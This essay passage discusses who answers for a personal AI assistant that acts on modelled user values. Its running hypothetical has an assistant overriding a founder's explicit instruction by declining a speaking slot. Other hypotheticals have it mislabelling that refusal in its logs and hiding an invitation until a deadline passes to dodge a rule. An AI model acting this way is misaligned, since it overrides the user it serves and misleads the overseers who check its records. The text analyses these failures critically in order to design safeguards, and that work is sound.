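Designers can defend the rules and training that shape an assistant's decisions without having seen every decision, just as a bank manager can defend a lending policy without having seen every application. They should first be able to explain what they treat as evidence of the user's values, including whether a complaint typed at midnight counts as much as a considered statement, whether purchases that an employer paid for count at all, and whether the assistant draws conclusions from what other people write about the user. If the assistant used data to overrule somebody, the fact that those data were available is a poor justification for using them.

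Designers can also explain how the assistant gets from those data to an ideal. If its instructions rank rest above career whenever the two conflict, whoever wrote that ranking can defend it. Often nobody will have written one, because the tendency came from training. The developer can then explain how it tested for such tendencies, and the deployer can explain why it let the assistant act on them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that engineers find it hard to talk to one another about the purpose of what they are building. A company that had to explain to users its model of a good life would first have to discuss it internally.

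The designer also chooses how sure the AI must be before it acts, and can be asked whether its predictions are right as often as that threshold implies. If the assistant acts on predictions only when it is at least 98% sure, no more than about 20 in every 1,000 such acts should be unwanted. If users reverse 100 of them, the assistant is overconfident, and there will be other mistakes that users didn't notice. The designer would then have to explain why they had not corrected the estimates or made the assistant ask more often. No such check works at level 4, so a designer who claims 98% confidence in a modelled ideal can't show that the figure is accurate, which is a good reason not to let the assistant act on that ideal.

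Finally, a designer can explain what happens when a user objects. The founder should know how to stop the assistant, how to undo what it did, and whether an objection changes the model or only the next action. No designer could reasonably defend an assistant that treated every objection as further evidence of weakness, because the founder could not correct it.

### Objections

One objection is that a designer can't answer for what somebody else values. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from a principle that seems to support this objection: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Under this principle, Tasklet could not promise that Heyneman would, on reflection, prefer to stay at home. Burgess also says that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, and gives the end user final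 responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

The designer has to answer for its decision to estimate the user's values and for what it let the assistant do with the estimate, but it does not have to promise anything about the values themselves. Burgess's point about acceptance also depends on the user having a chance to refuse. The founder had that chance when they switched the assistant on, but not when it wrote to the organisers. Burgess acknowledges that people often agree to terms and conditions "with only half a thought", so switching it on is weak evidence that the founder agreed to the refusal it sent. The objection is still a good reason to leave the decision to the founder.

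Another objection is that designers who have to explain their choices will make cautious ones. A company can easily defend an ideal of more sleep, more savings and fewer trips, so its assistant might end up assuming that every user ideally wants those things. Designers might also make the assistant ask about everything, since nobody will demand that they explain a harmless question.

When models predict individuals, they already tend to drift towards the average person, so there is a real danger that an assistant will attribute similar ideals to very different users. Designers would have to answer for that too, and could check for it by comparing the ideals that the assistant attributes to each user. If it told both ambitious founders and retired gardeners to travel less, the company would have to show that this advice came from each user's own data. The company could defend itself by showing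 that it used the same fair method for everyone, but not by pointing out that everyone got the same result.

Timidity is harder to prevent than overreach, because users complain about unwanted purchases but usually not about missed bargains. Designers should therefore record unnecessary questions and lost opportunities as well as unwanted acts. How much timidity matters also depends on how far the assistant would depart from its instructions. An assistant that asks before sending a letter its user dictated is useless, but asking before overruling the user does little harm.

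The privacy objection is the strongest of the three. A full record of the declined trip would contain the founder's messages, the sister's replies and perhaps a conclusion about the founder's marriage, which could be more sensitive than any message it came from. The sister never agreed to have her replies recorded, and a hacker, an employer or an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain the record.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a certification scheme under which online platforms could not block a user's AI agent merely because it was automated. To qualify, an agent would have to be open to audit and use as little data as possible. An assistant could do both by recording where a message is instead of copying it, and by keeping the sensitive parts under the user's control. The organisers need only learn that the assistant acted without approval, and the deployer could delete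 most records once the time for complaints had passed.

This solves only part of the problem, because a reference is useless after the founder deletes the message, and nobody can rerun the decision without the original data. A designer that wants its assistant to override users based on their private lives has to keep the evidence or give up the ability to explain the decision. The privacy objection is therefore also an argument against acting at level 4, since an assistant that only passes on an invitation needs no record of the founder's marriage.

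### Confirmation before serious acts

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers, with four duties that courts could check from a product's code, screens and logs. The first is to build in *constraint verification gates*, which require the AI to describe its plan and get the user's confirmation before an act that is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Coding assistants already ask before they run certain commands, but Yao notes that those checks guard against technical risks. An email that says "we agree" poses little technical risk but may commit the user to 24,000 francs.

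A user who confirms an act becomes answerable for it, provided the request for confirmation showed what mattered. The deployer remains answerable for the request. For the declined trip, the request should state that refusing goes against the founder's instruction and that the organisers may give the slot away. The confirmation rule also needs sensible thresholds, because almost every email affects somebody else.

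An obvious weakness of confirmation gates is that people may approve without reading, a possibility that Yao says researchers still have to test. If they do, a log full of approvals would make users look responsible for decisions they never considered. A deployer can look for signs of this. If most users approve large payments within a second, the company knows its confirmation step does little and should be answerable for continuing to rely on it. Reserving confirmation for fewer, more serious acts would probably help.

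Some users will switch confirmation off. Yao would treat this as a reason to hold them responsible if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, but their choice would not excuse a designer that treated "send replies autonomously" as permission to publish false accusations.

### Showing uncertainty and checking the course

Yao's second duty, *epistemic transparency*, requires an AI to show how sure it is, where its information came from and where it may be unreliable, whenever someone might rely on its advice for an important decision. A personal AI should distinguish "you asked for this" from "you have bought this before" and "I think you would be better off with this". This duty makes the designer answerable for how the AI presents its guesses, and gives users who ignore a clear warning less of an excuse. The labels fail if users stop noticing them, or if the sources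 the assistant names are not the ones that influenced it. Showing a percentage beside a modelled ideal would be worse than showing none, because it would suggest to users that somebody had checked.

The third duty, *runtime grounding*, requires the AI to check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's expressed goals. Yao suggests renewing permissions, limiting the number of actions between checks, or having a separate evaluator review the agent's course. A single permission at set-up is a weak safeguard for an assistant that runs for months. The word "expressed" matters because a check against the founder's instruction to get a speaking slot would have stopped the refusal, while a check against the assistant's model of the founder's ideals would have allowed it. The deployer is answerable for choosing the standard and the evaluator. Even an expressed goal can be out of date, and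 a second language model with the same assumptions about a good life might repeat the first one's mistake.

### Records that mark the level

The fourth duty is *forensic logging*. The company that controls the logging must keep records of prompts, actions, approvals, permissions and checks in a form that reveals tampering. Because that company may also be the defendant, Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or make the company prove its case.

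A log of actions would show that the assistant declined the trip, but not whether it was following an instruction or overruling one. To show that, the record must also include the level of extrapolation. The table gives an invented record of the refusal and lists who could be asked about each part.

| Item | Entry | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Declined the speaking slot by email at 2.14 a.m. | Deployer, for allowing it |
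| Level | 4, against a stated instruction | Deployer, for the classification |
| User's instruction | "Get me a speaking slot" | User |
| Evidence for declining | Two messages to a sister and one cancelled trip | Deployer, for counting these |
| Evidence against | Nine earlier conferences without complaint | Deployer, for the weight given to these |
| Approval | None; "smart scheduling" was on | User, for the setting; deployer, for its description |
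| Software | Versions of the model, instructions and memory | Developer and deployer |

The assistant should not be the only judge of the level, because it could describe a refusal as a means to the founder's wider goals and mark it level 2. Counting any act that conflicts with a current instruction as level 4, unless the user has approved it, would catch many such errors. Staff could check a sample of the other acts, with the users' permission.

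Few users will read a raw log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a way to turn the record of an agent's steps into a structured report and a short plain-language summary. Both are based on what the agent did, so they are more dependable than the reasons it gives when asked afterwards. But the order of events doesn't establish their cause. The assistant may have opened the sister's messages just before declining, but declined for another reason.

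### Asking about an ideal, and correcting it

The simplest protection at level 4 is to let the assistant use a modelled ideal to ask a question but not to act. It could write, "You have twice said that January conferences exhaust you. Do you still want to go?" The founder is then responsible for the decision and, if they withdraw, can give the organisers their own reasons. The designer is responsible for the assistant's question.

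A question can also pressure someone. An assistant that raises the matter every evening, or mentions the sister but not the nine successful conferences, is steering the founder. The assistant could also get around the rule without sending anything, by putting the invitation where the founder won't see it until the deadline has passed. So the rule must cover what the assistant hides or delays as well as what it sends. A deployer could allow narrow exceptions for emergencies, but it should define them beforehand and have the assistant report each use as soon as the user is available.

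Users also need a way to correct the model. The founder should be able to see that the assistant has concluded "prefers home to conferences", check the evidence, and delete or rewrite the entry. The correction should take effect at once, even if the assistant predicts that the founder will regret it. If the assistant has good evidence that the founder is making excuses, it can raise the subject later. The designer is then answerable for how the assistant responds to objections, and the user is partly answerable for any mistaken entry they saw and left alone.

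Editing the list on the screen won't correct the assistant if it relies on something else. Deleting "prefers home to conferences" may leave the same messages in its memory, and it will draw the same conclusion from them next week. If the deployer has trained a model on the founder's messages, removing the entry won't undo the training. The deployer should test a correction by giving the assistant a similar invitation in a simulation and checking whether it still tries to decline. The organisers can't edit the founder's model, and probably shouldn't be able to see it. They need a way to reach the founder and ask whether the withdrawal is real before they give the slot to someone else.
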